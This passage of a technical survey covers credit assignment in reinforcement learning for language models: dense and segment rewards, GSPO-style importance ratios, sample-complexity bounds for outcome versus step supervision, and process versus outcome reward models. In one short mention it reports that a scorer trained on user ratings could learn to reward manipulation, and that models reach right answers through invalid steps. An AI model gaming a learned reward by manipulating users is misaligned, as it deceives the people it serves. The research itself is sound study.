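### Moving the reward to earlier tokens

Several methods keep PPO but give it rewards before the end of the response. In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) introduce Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which first trains a policy with DPO and uses its log-ratio for each token as a reward. RTO adds a score for the whole response and then trains a new policy with PPO. Starting from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, they also tested versions that gave the same token rewards later. The table gives win rates in percent.

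| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, score at the end | 19.5 | 12.9 | 15.6 |
| RTO reward, all at the end | 21.1 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| RTO reward, after each sentence | 23.8 | 19.2 | 19.7 |
| RTO reward, after each token | 27.0 | 22.5 | 21.4 |
| Token rewards, total equal to the response score | 27.5 | 21.7 | 19.9 |

The runs in the three RTO rows give any given response the same total reward, so they have the same optimal policy. The improvement from 21.1 to 27.0 comes from the timing of the reward. The run in the last row keeps nearly all of the gain even though it subtracts the DPO rewards back out at the final token, which turns them into pure potential-based shaping. The comparison with ordinary PPO is less controlled, because that run used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while RTO used a 1-billion-parameter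 one alongside the DPO model.

Shaping lowers the true value of a state and of every action in it by the same amount, so the true advantages don't change. It can help PPO only because PPO's estimates are imperfect. The early rewards give the value network information it would otherwise have to learn from final scores. REINFORCE with one score per response would gain nothing from shaping, because the total reward stays the same.

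In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) divide the final score among the tokens in proportion to the attention weights in the reward model's last layer, which avoids training a second model. They report faster and more stable training in three settings and prove that the method is a form of potential-based shaping.

The proof assumes that the text so far determines the final score. This is true if the policy always writes its most likely next token, but during training it usually samples, so later tokens can change the score. They then also change the shares of the score given to earlier tokens, but a later token's return leaves out this effect because it only sums rewards from that token onwards. If the earlier tokens have 90% of the attention weight, the last token's return is only 10% of the score, even if that token determined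 the score. Chan and colleagues often keep part of the score as a reward at the end, which reduces this distortion.

### Actions larger than a token

A token may be too small a unit to judge, since it can be a fragment of a word. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) start a new segment wherever the next token is hard for the model to predict, assuming that the words within a phrase are easier to predict than its beginning. They train a reward model to score each segment, using only preferences between complete responses. Each cell gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate followed by the Arena-Hard win rate, in percent.

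| Starting model | Reward for whole response | Reward for each token | Reward for each segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini Instruct | 27.1 / 31.3 | 27.8 / 27.2 | 31.1 / 34.0 |
| Phi3.1-mini | 19.4 / 19.5 | 22.5 / 23.2 | 26.2 / 28.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.2 / 18.7 | 23.8 / 26.0 | 25.1 / 30.4 |

Segment rewards did best in all six comparisons, while token rewards did worse than a whole-response reward in one. Two further runs with Phi3-mini show that the reward model has to suit the point at which scores are given. When Yin and colleagues used the segment model to give one score at the end, the AlpacaEval rate fell from 31.1 to 27.2. When they used an ordinary whole-response reward model to score segments, it fell to 14.4. A model trained to compare finished responses may give meaningless scores to unfinished ones.

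Yin and colleagues average the segment rewards to score a complete response, but their PPO objective sums them. The run with one score at the end may therefore treat long responses differently from the run with segment rewards, so it is an imperfect control for timing.

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps the reward at the end of the response but makes the actions larger. PPO treats each block of consecutive tokens, typically five, as one macro action with a single advantage and a single probability ratio. On Reddit summaries, this raised the average reward-model score from 0.84 to 1.41 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 1.90 to 2.47 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The share of programming problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved on the first attempt rose from 7.0% to 9.5%.

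People preferred the macro-action summaries to those from token-level PPO in 74% of cases for the smaller model and 69% for the larger, but in dialogue they preferred the macro-action responses in only 52% and 56%. Each rate is based on 50 examples, so its margin of error is about 13 points. GPT-4 and the human judges agreed on only 58% and 64% of the summary comparisons, so results that rely on GPT-4 alone should be treated with caution.

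Chai and colleagues also varied the number of tokens in each block. Every size they tried beat single tokens on the reward model's scores. Treating the entire response as one action scored highest on summaries, while blocks of ten did best in dialogue. When GPT-4 rated the summaries, those from blocks of five had the best balance of ratings.

This is compatible with the RTO results, where finer rewards worked better, because RTO adds information about which tokens matter, whereas macro actions only reduce the number of predictions PPO has to make. Grouping tokens into blocks of five turns a 200-token response into 40 actions. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the final reward's direct weight in the first action's advantage rises from 0.00004 to 0.14, so a poor value network does less damage. Relying less on the value network would also explain why PPO did better with a high $\lambda$ in the 2024 comparison.

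The main comparisons in Zhong et al., Yin et al. and Chai et al. all use PPO as the reinforcement learning baseline, and none includes RLOO. They show that better credit assignment can improve PPO, but they don't test whether it beats a shared score with a good group baseline.

### One probability ratio for the whole response

The gradient identity assumes that the current policy generated the response. Developers often generate a large batch of responses and then update the policy several times, so later updates use responses from an older version. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one.

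The weight can be a ratio for the whole response or for each token, and Han and Hu show that the two choices estimate gradients of different objectives. A response-level ratio estimates the gradient of the true average reward. A token-level ratio corrects for the change in how the policy chooses each token, but not for the change in how likely it is to produce the text before that token. Suppose the current policy is half as likely as the old one to write a response's first token, but equally likely to write each later token given the text before it. The response-level ratio halves the weight of every token, whereas the token-level ratio halves only the first token's weight, even though the text leading to the later tokens has also become half as likely.

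The error of the token-level objective is small if the two policies are close. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) bounds this error by $2A_{\max}\big(\sum_t \varepsilon_t\big)^2$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage and $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest difference between the policies' next-token distributions at position $t$. Doubling the sum of these differences quadruples the bound.

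The response-level ratio has no such error, but it is a product over all tokens and can vary widely. If each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the log-ratio of a 10,000-token response has a standard deviation of 2. Ratios of 7.4 and 0.14 would then be common, and a few responses could dominate a batch.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, proposed a compromise called GSPO, which Alibaba used to train its Qwen3 models. It keeps GRPO's group advantages but replaces the separate token ratios with their geometric mean:

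$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

GSPO gives every token in the response this same weight, and it clips the whole response or none of it. The upper clipping limit in the main experiment was 1.0004, compared with 1.27 for GRPO. For a 1,000-token response, the GSPO limit still allows the probability of the whole response to rise by about 49% before clipping stops a positive update.

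Zheng and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. After one update, about 10% of the experts the model used for the same response had changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate. GRPO needed an extra procedure that reused the old choice of experts, while GSPO trained stably without it. GSPO also scored higher on mathematics and programming tests with the same computation, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO.

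"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" (GSPO) argues that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward, and that GRPO's token ratios misapply importance sampling. The experiments support GSPO better than this argument does. Token ratios are a valid correction for the surrogate objective that Han and Hu describe. GSPO's own ratio isn't the exact correction for a whole response, because it takes the nth root of the response's probability ratio, where n is the number of tokens. A 200-token response that has become 7.3 times as likely therefore gets a weight of only 1.01.

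Clipping may account for most of GSPO's benefit. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports that removing the importance weights while keeping the response-level clipping left the training curves mostly unchanged. This was a preliminary test on one model and one mathematics dataset, but the result makes sense because the weights are usually close to 1.

Clipping or truncating the ratios can also cause the baseline to bias the update. Han and Hu show that the weighted gradients then no longer average to zero, so adding the same constant to every reward can change the update. Subtracting the group average solves this for response-level ratios, but generally leaves a bias for token-level ratios unless the algorithm also subtracts the average of the weighted gradients.

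### Training practice in 2026

One score per trajectory is still common in 2026, but researchers disagree about the unit for the probability ratio. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO at every stage of agent training, and *Glasseek* (2026) bases its search agent's training on it. GSPO also has a variant that allows different advantages within a response, which Zheng and colleagues intended for cases such as crediting an agent's turns separately.

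Other researchers have looked for a unit between the token and the response. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) argues for blocks of several tokens, and *HISPO* (2026) divides the response into segments according to the model's uncertainty. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) combines token and response ratios, on the grounds that a single ratio obscures differences between tokens. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) multiplies the ratios up to each token, which corrects for both the token and the text before it, but the product becomes noisier as the response gets longer.

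FlashREINFORCE, the method from Hu and colleagues at Nvidia, deliberately combines token-level and trajectory-level units. It samples one response per prompt, subtracts the batch's average reward, and gives every token the resulting advantage. It uses token-level ratios without clipping them, but drops an entire trajectory if the policy has drifted too far on average from the version that generated it. Masking individual tokens instead would leave the remaining tokens in contexts that the current policy might rarely produce, and a variant that did this collapsed after about 1,200 updates.

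When every token shares one score, it also matters how training accounts for response length. Suppose a batch contains a 100-token success and a 300-token failure, with advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. Averaging over all 400 tokens gives the failure three times the weight of the success. Averaging within each response first, as FlashREINFORCE, GRPO and GSPO do, gives them equal weight. When Hu and colleagues switched to averaging over all tokens, responses grew until 45% of them hit the length limit. But averaging within responses penalizes each token in a long failure less than each token in a short one. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) modifies GSPO to remove length bias.

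In mathematics tests with a Python tool, FlashREINFORCE averaged 67.1% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 60.3% for GRPO after the same number of sampled responses. With a smaller Qwen model, the averages were 37.0% and 30.3%, and the GRPO model had stopped using the tool. These comparisons changed several parts of the algorithm at once. When Hu and colleagues changed only the sampling and the baseline, sampling either one response to each of 128 prompts or four to each of 32, the two versions finished within half a point.

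## How much more data does feedback on whole trajectories require?

If a trajectory's score is the sum of the rewards for its steps, learning from the score alone takes more data than learning from the separate rewards, but the extra data needed grows only polynomially with the trajectory's length. If a trajectory succeeds only when every step is right, the extra data needed can grow exponentially with length. These are limits on what any algorithm can learn from the data, unlike gradient noise, which depends on the algorithm used.

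### Sample complexity and coverage

Sample complexity is the number of trajectories an algorithm needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose average total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. It depends on the horizon $H$, the number of actions in a trajectory. In offline learning, where the dataset is fixed, it also depends on how often the policy that produced the data, called the behaviour policy $\mu$, did what a good policy $\pi$ would do. There are two common measures of this coverage:

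$$C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi) = \max_{h,\,s_h,\,a_h} \frac{P_{\pi}(s_h, a_h)}{P_{\mu}(s_h, a_h)}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{traj}}(\pi) = \max_{\tau} \frac{P_{\pi}(\tau)}{P_{\mu}(\tau)}$$

Here $P_{\pi}(s_h, a_h)$ is the probability that $\pi$ reaches state $s_h$ at step $h$ and takes action $a_h$, and $P_\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that it produces the whole trajectory $\tau$. A larger number means worse coverage.

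Suppose a policy sets three switches in order, each to A or B, and the state shows only which switch comes next. The behaviour policy flips a fair coin for each switch, while the best policy always chooses A. At each switch, the best policy chooses A twice as often as the behaviour policy, so state-action coverage is 2. But the best policy always produces AAA, which the behaviour policy produces one time in eight, so trajectory coverage is 8. With 20 switches, state-action coverage is still 2, while trajectory coverage is 1,048,576.

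### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that state-action coverage can be enough even when the data contains only total rewards. Their method uses half the data to fit a reward function whose step rewards add up to the observed totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_i \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^{(i)}, a_h^{(i)}) - R_i\Big)^2$$

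It then uses $\hat r$ to label every step in the other half and runs an ordinary offline algorithm on the result.

Suppose a machine has two switches, each set to A or B, and each setting adds a fixed number of points to the total. In the data, AA earns 3 points, AB earns 1 and BA earns 2. Changing the second switch from A to B lowers the total by 2, so BB must earn 0, although it never appears in the data. We can't tell from the totals how AA's 3 points divide between the switches, but the best policy doesn't depend on that division. With 20 switches there are over a million combinations, but the exact totals for 21 of them are enough to work out the rest. Those 21 are a starting combination and the 20 that differ from it by one switch.

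Errors in the fitted step rewards could cancel in the data and then add up under a new policy. To limit this, the proof uses states that many trajectories pass through. Suppose the total of $\hat r$ is two points too high along one route to such a state and correct along another. The same continuations follow both routes, so no error in the later rewards can make both totals correct, and some totals in the data must fit badly. If the totals fit well, the error before such a state must be nearly the same on every route, and the later error must offset it. This argument can fail at rarely visited states, but a new policy visits those at most $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ times as often as the behaviour policy.

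The resulting bound, ignoring constants and logarithms, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[f(\tau)^2\big] \lesssim H^3\, C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]$$

where $f(\tau)$ is the error in a trajectory's fitted total. With 20 switches, $H^3 C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is 16,000, compared with 1,048,576 for trajectory coverage. With 40 switches, the figures are 128,000 and about a trillion.

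If each trajectory's total reward lies between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's estimated value is of order $\sqrt{H^3 C_{\mathrm{sa}}/n}$ for $n$ trajectories, with a further logarithmic factor for the number of candidate reward functions. The true reward function must be among the candidates. The basic method also needs good coverage of every policy that the offline algorithm might choose. Jia and colleagues give a pessimistic version that evaluates each policy under the least favourable model that fits the data and needs good coverage only of the best policy.

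### Why advantages work as step rewards

A learner that can restart from an intermediate state can also turn outcomes into step rewards by running some policy $\mu$ from that state to the end many times and estimating the advantage of each action. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy, even a poor one, are valid step rewards. When transitions are deterministic, these advantages are the true rewards after potential-based shaping, with $V^{\mu}$ as the potential. They add up to $R(\tau) - V^{\mu}(s_1)$ along every trajectory, so the best policy stays the same. With random transitions, this equality holds on average.

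The Q-values sum to $R(\tau)$ plus the values of all the later states, because they don't have $V^{\mu}(s_t)$ subtracted as advantages do. This sum counts future reward more than once and favours routes through states where $\mu$ does well.

Jia and colleagues give a two-step example, which we can picture with two rooms. The learner first enters the left or right room, for no reward, and then chooses between two actions. The rewards for the better and worse actions are 1 and 0 in the left room, and 2/3 and 1/2 in the right room. The policy $\mu$ goes left and would take the worse action in either room.

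| Route | True reward | Sum of advantages | Sum of Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Left, worse action | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right, better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 |
| Right, worse action | 1/2 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |

A learner that maximises the sum of Q-values goes right and earns 2/3 instead of 1. Advantages give the correct totals, but the learner must still plan ahead, because picking the larger advantage at the first step would also make it go right. Within a single state, Q-values and advantages rank actions identically, so the problem arises only when an algorithm adds up Q-values as if they were rewards. The example proves that this can fail but not that it often does. Researchers have used both Q-values and advantages to label reasoning steps automatically.

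### The price of a single score

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, give an algorithm that needs on the order of $H^4 C_{\mathrm{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, ignoring logarithms, where $H$ is the horizon and $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is the state-action coverage. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so totals can reach $H$. The algorithm estimates step rewards and values together and evaluates each policy pessimistically. Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can improve on $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case, even when $C_{\mathrm{sa}} = 2$. With rewards scaled the same way, Jia and colleagues' bound grows as $H^5$.

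Ren and Xie cite an earlier lower bound of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for data with a reward at every step. If $\varepsilon$ stays the same number of points, doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the worst-case data requirement by 16 with one score per trajectory and by at least 8 with step rewards. If $\varepsilon$ is instead a fixed share of the highest possible total, the factors are 4 and 2.

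The $H^4$ bound comes from a hard case in which the learner sets a row of switches using a very noisy score. Suppose there are 20 switches, and the better setting of each is worth 0.55 points on average and the worse setting 0.45. The learner receives one label per trajectory, either 0 or 20, whose average equals the trajectory's expected total. Changing one switch moves that average by 0.1, while the label has a standard deviation of about 10.

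The table shows roughly how many trajectories it takes for the effect of one switch to reach two standard errors, if half the trajectories use each setting.

| Feedback on each trajectory | Standard deviation | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| A separate 0-or-1 reward for each switch | 0.5 | 400 |
| The sum of those 20 rewards | 2.2 | 8,000 |
| One label of 0 or 20 | 10 | 160,000 |

The last two rows both give one score per trajectory, but the amounts of data they require differ by a factor of 20. Much of the data needed in this hard case is therefore due to noise in the score. If the score equalled the expected total exactly, only 21 well-chosen trajectories would be needed. With separate rewards, this problem would need only about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, so the $H^3$ bound must come from harder problems. The single extra factor of $H$ comes from comparing worst cases over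 many problems, and the gap on a particular problem can be larger or smaller.

Ren and Xie prove a similar bound for preferences between trajectories. Its main term also grows as $H^4 C_{\mathrm{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$, but it includes a constant that grows roughly as $e^{\gamma H}$, where $\gamma$ is the number by which the Bradley-Terry model multiplies reward differences. When $\gamma$ is 1, people choose the worse of two trajectories about once in 22,000 comparisons if the rewards differ by 10 points, and about once in 60,000 if they differ by 11, so telling those two differences apart takes tens of thousands of labels. The bound is useful mainly when the compared trajectories have fairly similar rewards.

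### When every step must be right

When one error makes a whole trajectory worthless, as in a proof, the outcome is the product rather than the sum of the step rewards, each of which is 0 or 1. Ren and Xie show that the amount of data needed to learn from outcomes can then be exponential.

Their example works like a lock with $H$ switches that opens only if all of them are right. The data consists of random settings and whether each one opened the lock. For any learner, there is some combination for which the expected success rate falls short of perfect by at least

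$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 - \frac{n}{2^{H-1}}\right)$$

after $n$ attempts. Getting the shortfall below 1/8 takes more than $2^{H-2}$ attempts, which is 262,144 for 20 switches. If every switch had a light showing whether it was right, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination.

State-action coverage is 2 in this example, as it was when rewards added up. With a sum, changing one switch has the same effect however the others are set. On the lock, changing a switch has no effect unless the other 19 are already right, so a failed attempt rules out only one combination in about a million.

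Ren and Xie measure this loss of information by comparing differences in step rewards with differences in outcomes. Suppose two locks have combinations that differ at one switch. The reward for that switch differs on every attempt, but the outcomes differ for only two of the 1,048,576 settings. Ren and Xie prove that learning takes a polynomial number of trajectories when this loss and a similar loss in calculating values are both limited. Their result also requires a rule for combining rewards that lets values be calculated backwards from the end.

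### When the learner chooses what to try

An online learner collects its own trajectories, so it can concentrate on promising actions. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) proved that it can learn from total rewards with a number of trajectories that grows as $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ times the complexity of the candidate reward and value functions, times coverability. Coverability is the best state-action coverage that any dataset could provide for all policies at once. With two settings per switch, it is at most 2.

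When coverability is large, totals can be exponentially worse than step rewards, even at a horizon of 2. Chen and colleagues construct a task in which the learner picks a direction $a$ from a long list, hoping to match a hidden direction $v$ in $d$-dimensional space. The two steps have these average rewards:

$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[1 + a \cdot v + \max(0,\, a \cdot v - b)\big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[1 - a \cdot v\big]$$

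The second reward shows how close the guess is, so a learner that sees both rewards can find $v$ with about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. In the total, the two $a \cdot v$ terms cancel:

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\max(0,\, a \cdot v - b)$$

The directions on the list are far enough apart that the last term is zero for every wrong guess. With $b = 2/3$, each wrong guess earns 2/3 on average and the right one earns 7/9, so a wrong guess close to the right direction earns no more than any other wrong guess. The list can contain about 640 million directions when $d$ is 100, and the number of trajectories needed grows exponentially with $d$.

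Chen and colleagues also show that an online learner can keep choosing a worse action if it fits a reward function first and then explores as though that function were correct. In their example, the first step always gives a reward of 0.20, and the second gives 0.20 for action A or 0.19 for action B. A learner that has tried only B has observed totals of 0.39. It might estimate that the first step gives 0 and the second gives 0.38 for A and 0.39 for B, which fits the data as well as the true rewards do. It would then never try A, whose true total is 0.40. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating rewards and values together and favouring estimates that allow for a better policy.

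### What carries over to language models

State-action coverage helps because different trajectories pass through the same states. In the usual description of text generation, this doesn't happen, because the state is the prompt and everything written so far. The last state and the last token together contain the entire response, so

$$P_{\pi}(s_H, a_H) = P_{\pi}(\tau)$$

State-action coverage equals trajectory coverage. It can't be smaller, because it is the largest ratio over all steps, and the ratios at the last step are exactly those for complete trajectories. It can't be larger either, because the probability of a state and action is the sum of the probabilities of the trajectories that contain them, and the ratio of two such sums never exceeds the largest ratio for a single trajectory.

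If the state in the 20-switch example recorded every earlier setting, state-action coverage would rise from 2 to 1,048,576. The bound for totals would still be polynomial in $H$ and $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$, but $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ would grow exponentially with $H$. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this happens when DPO treats each token as an action. They describe their bounds as better suited to tasks such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same state.

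Standard guarantees for step rewards also depend on state-action coverage, so they can become just as weak. Even if outcome supervision requires only a polynomial factor more data, both guarantees can therefore be too weak to be useful.

This is a limitation of the guarantees and doesn't prove that language models need exponentially many examples. The ratios treat two prefixes as unrelated even if they differ by only one unimportant word, while a neural network can apply what it learns from one to the other. In the two-switch example, the learner could predict the total for BB only because the reward for the second switch didn't depend on the first. A reward model that makes similar assumptions about text may need far less data than the worst case, if those assumptions are right. Ren and Xie note that coverage could instead be measured only against the functions the learner is considering,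 which would take these assumptions into account.

The KL penalty also limits how bad coverage can get. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, this factor is at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, however long the response is.

### How much does a good starting model help?

The lock is hard to open because random settings almost never succeed. A pretrained model may succeed much more often. Suppose it answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$. Keeping only its correct answers, in their original proportions, gives a policy that always succeeds. That policy makes each correct answer $1/p$ times as likely as before, so the trajectory coverage is $1/p$. For a model that succeeds half the time, the coverage is 2, even if its answers are thousands of tokens long.

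Length still matters if every extra step is another chance to fail. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, notes that a process with 100 steps, each 99% reliable, gets every step right only about 37% of the time. The table extends this calculation, assuming that errors are independent and that a single error makes the whole process fail.

| Accuracy per step | Steps | Chance that all are right | Trajectory coverage |
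|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 0.0001% | 1,048,576 |
| 90% | 20 | 12% | 8 |
| 99% | 100 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% | 2.7 |

A more accurate model can handle longer tasks before coverage becomes a problem, but the data needed still grows exponentially with task length at any fixed accuracy below 100%. To keep the same success rate on a task ten times as long, the model has to make errors about a tenth as often.

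Frequent success also makes it easier to find individual mistakes. Suppose a model with 99% accuracy over 100 steps makes a particular mistake at one step in 1% of its attempts. In 1,000 attempts, the mistake appears about ten times, and all of those attempts fail. If the mistake were harmless, each would fail about 63% of the time, and the chance of all ten failing would be about 1%. Ten failures are therefore fairly strong evidence about one suspected step, though checking many steps at once would take more data. A person labelling each step would find the mistake after about 100 attempts on average, so finding it from outcomes takes roughly ten times as many attempts here, compared with hundreds of thousands of times as many on the lock.

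If a model can recover from early errors, the outcome contains less information about them. Emadi models reasoning as a chain in which each later step makes good and bad earlier steps harder to tell apart, and proves that the information about a step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps between it and the outcome. If each step preserved 85% of the information, about 4% would remain after 20 steps. But an early choice that barely changes the chance of success has a small advantage, so missing it reduces reward only slightly. Missing an early error matters more if the reasoning itself has to be valid, since a model can reach the right answer after an invalid step.

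A model can also have a high average success rate but almost never answer some prompts correctly. If it always solves half of its prompts and never solves the rest, its average is 50%, but it produces no successful examples for the unsolved half. Those prompts remain as hard as the lock unless the model can apply something it learned from the others.

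## Does checking each reasoning step work better than checking the final answer?

Step-level scores are better than final-answer scores for choosing among solutions that a model has already written, especially on hard problems. In training, they often speed up learning and add a point or two of accuracy, but rewards for the final answer alone have also produced very accurate models. The case for step-level feedback is stronger when the reasoning itself has to be sound, because a model can reach a right answer through wrong steps.

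### Building a step-level reward model

A step-level reward model, usually called a process reward model, reads a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step. An outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right. Most comparisons of the two use mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Common tests are GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (high-school competition problems).

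People can label the steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-4 write solutions with one step per line and asked people to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. The researchers then fine-tuned another GPT-4 model to predict the labels, using each solution only up to its first wrong step. They scored a complete solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 95% each score 0.60 and twenty score 0.36, so the product favours short solutions. Taking the lowest step score instead would give both 0.95.

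A cheaper method labels each step using sampled continuations instead of people. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a model finish each partial solution eight times and checked the final answers. The soft label for the latest step is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, while the hard label is 1 if any of them do and 0 otherwise. They trained their reward model on hard labels because these were easier to use with standard software.

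Hard labels can be very unreliable on difficult problems. If the model succeeds from a correct step only 10% of the time, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time, and the correct step is labeled 0. If it recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the wrong step is labeled 1 in 57% of cases. Even a perfect estimate would differ from a human label, because people judge whether a step is right, while continuations measure whether a particular model can still reach the answer from there.

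### Early comparisons on GSM8K and MATH

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. One version learned to imitate the dataset's written solutions, which is a form of process feedback. Another learned only from final answers. It started with five worked examples in its prompt and wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the solutions that ended in the right number.

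They also trained two scorers, one on final answers alone and the other on final answers plus 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. Both produce a score after every step, so even the scorer trained only on final answers can judge partial solutions. In the table, each model wrote 96 solutions per test problem, and either a majority vote or a scorer chose among them. The last column gives the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained at least one wrong step.

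| Training | Chosen by | Wrong answers | Wrong steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome-trained scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome-trained scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Step-trained scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning from outcome-trained scorer, no imitation | Outcome-trained scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |
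| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from outcome-trained scorer | Outcome-trained scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from step-trained scorer | Step-trained scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With a majority vote, training on final answers and training on reasoning steps gave similar numbers of wrong answers, but solutions with right answers contained wrong steps more often after training on final answers (19.8% versus 11.4%). In one such solution, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total of 12 face masks. These estimates are noisy because people checked only 200 problems per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one were enough. For the 11.4% figure, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%.

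Sound reasoning didn't require step labels in this experiment. Without any imitation, wrong steps fell from 12.4% with rewards for the final answer to 5.5% with rewards from the outcome-trained scorer. The scorer's predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels 77% of the time, even though it had been trained on the final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for the scorer than working out the final answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other settings, if manipulating users raises their ratings, a scorer trained on those ratings could learn to reward manipulation.

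Lightman and colleagues used the harder MATH problems, a stronger model and far more human feedback, with 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Their step-trained scorer chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat an outcome-trained scorer at every number of candidates, and its lead grew as the number increased. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the step-trained scorer was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained scorer and 61.3% for a majority vote.

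The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so these results don't isolate the effect of the labels. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues used their large step-trained scorer in place of people to label identical sets of solutions for training smaller scorers. The smaller scorers trained on step labels did better at every training-set size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. This is good evidence that step labels improve ranking on hard problems, but the researchers didn't use their scorers to train the model that wrote the solutions.

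### Does better ranking lead to better training?

A scorer that ranks a fixed model's solutions well can still be a poor source of rewards. Training changes the model to get higher scores, which can teach it to produce solutions that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

Uesato and colleagues also measured how often their models were wrong when writing a single solution, always choosing the most likely next token. After imitation alone, 41.1% of answers were wrong. Further training reduced this to 35.0% with final-answer rewards, 34.4% with the step-trained scorer and 31.2% with the outcome-trained scorer. The step-trained scorer was slightly better at ranking but produced a less accurate model. One possible reason is the small number of human labels.

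Wang and colleagues tested a step scorer, trained on automatically generated labels, for both ranking solutions and training a model. The table compares it with an outcome-trained scorer. For ranking, each scorer chose among 256 solutions. For training, PPO used rewards given either after each step or only at the end, and the trained model then wrote one solution.

| Use | Model | GSM8K, outcome | GSM8K, steps | MATH, outcome | MATH, steps |
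|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Llama 2 70B | 91.8% | 93.2% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| Ranking | DeepSeek 67B | 92.6% | 93.3% | 45.3% | 47.0% |
| Training | Llama 2 7B | 70.8% | 73.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Training | Mistral 7B | 81.8% | 84.1% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Step scores did better in every comparison, although several of the gains are small enough that each could be due to chance. Training with step scores also gave higher final accuracy, but those experiments compared two learned scorers. They didn't test whether step scores beat a program that checks the final answer.

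Step scores can also help to choose whole responses for DPO. In *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) estimated step scores from sampled continuations and multiplied them to score each solution. Ordinary DPO on outcomes can only prefer a right answer to a wrong one, so they added pairs in which both answers were right but one had better-scoring steps. This raised accuracy on LogiQA-v2, a test of logical reasoning, from 53.1% to 55.5%. After another round of training, accuracy was 56.7% without the added pairs and 57.3% with them. Better judgements of steps therefore helped even though each response still received a single preference label.

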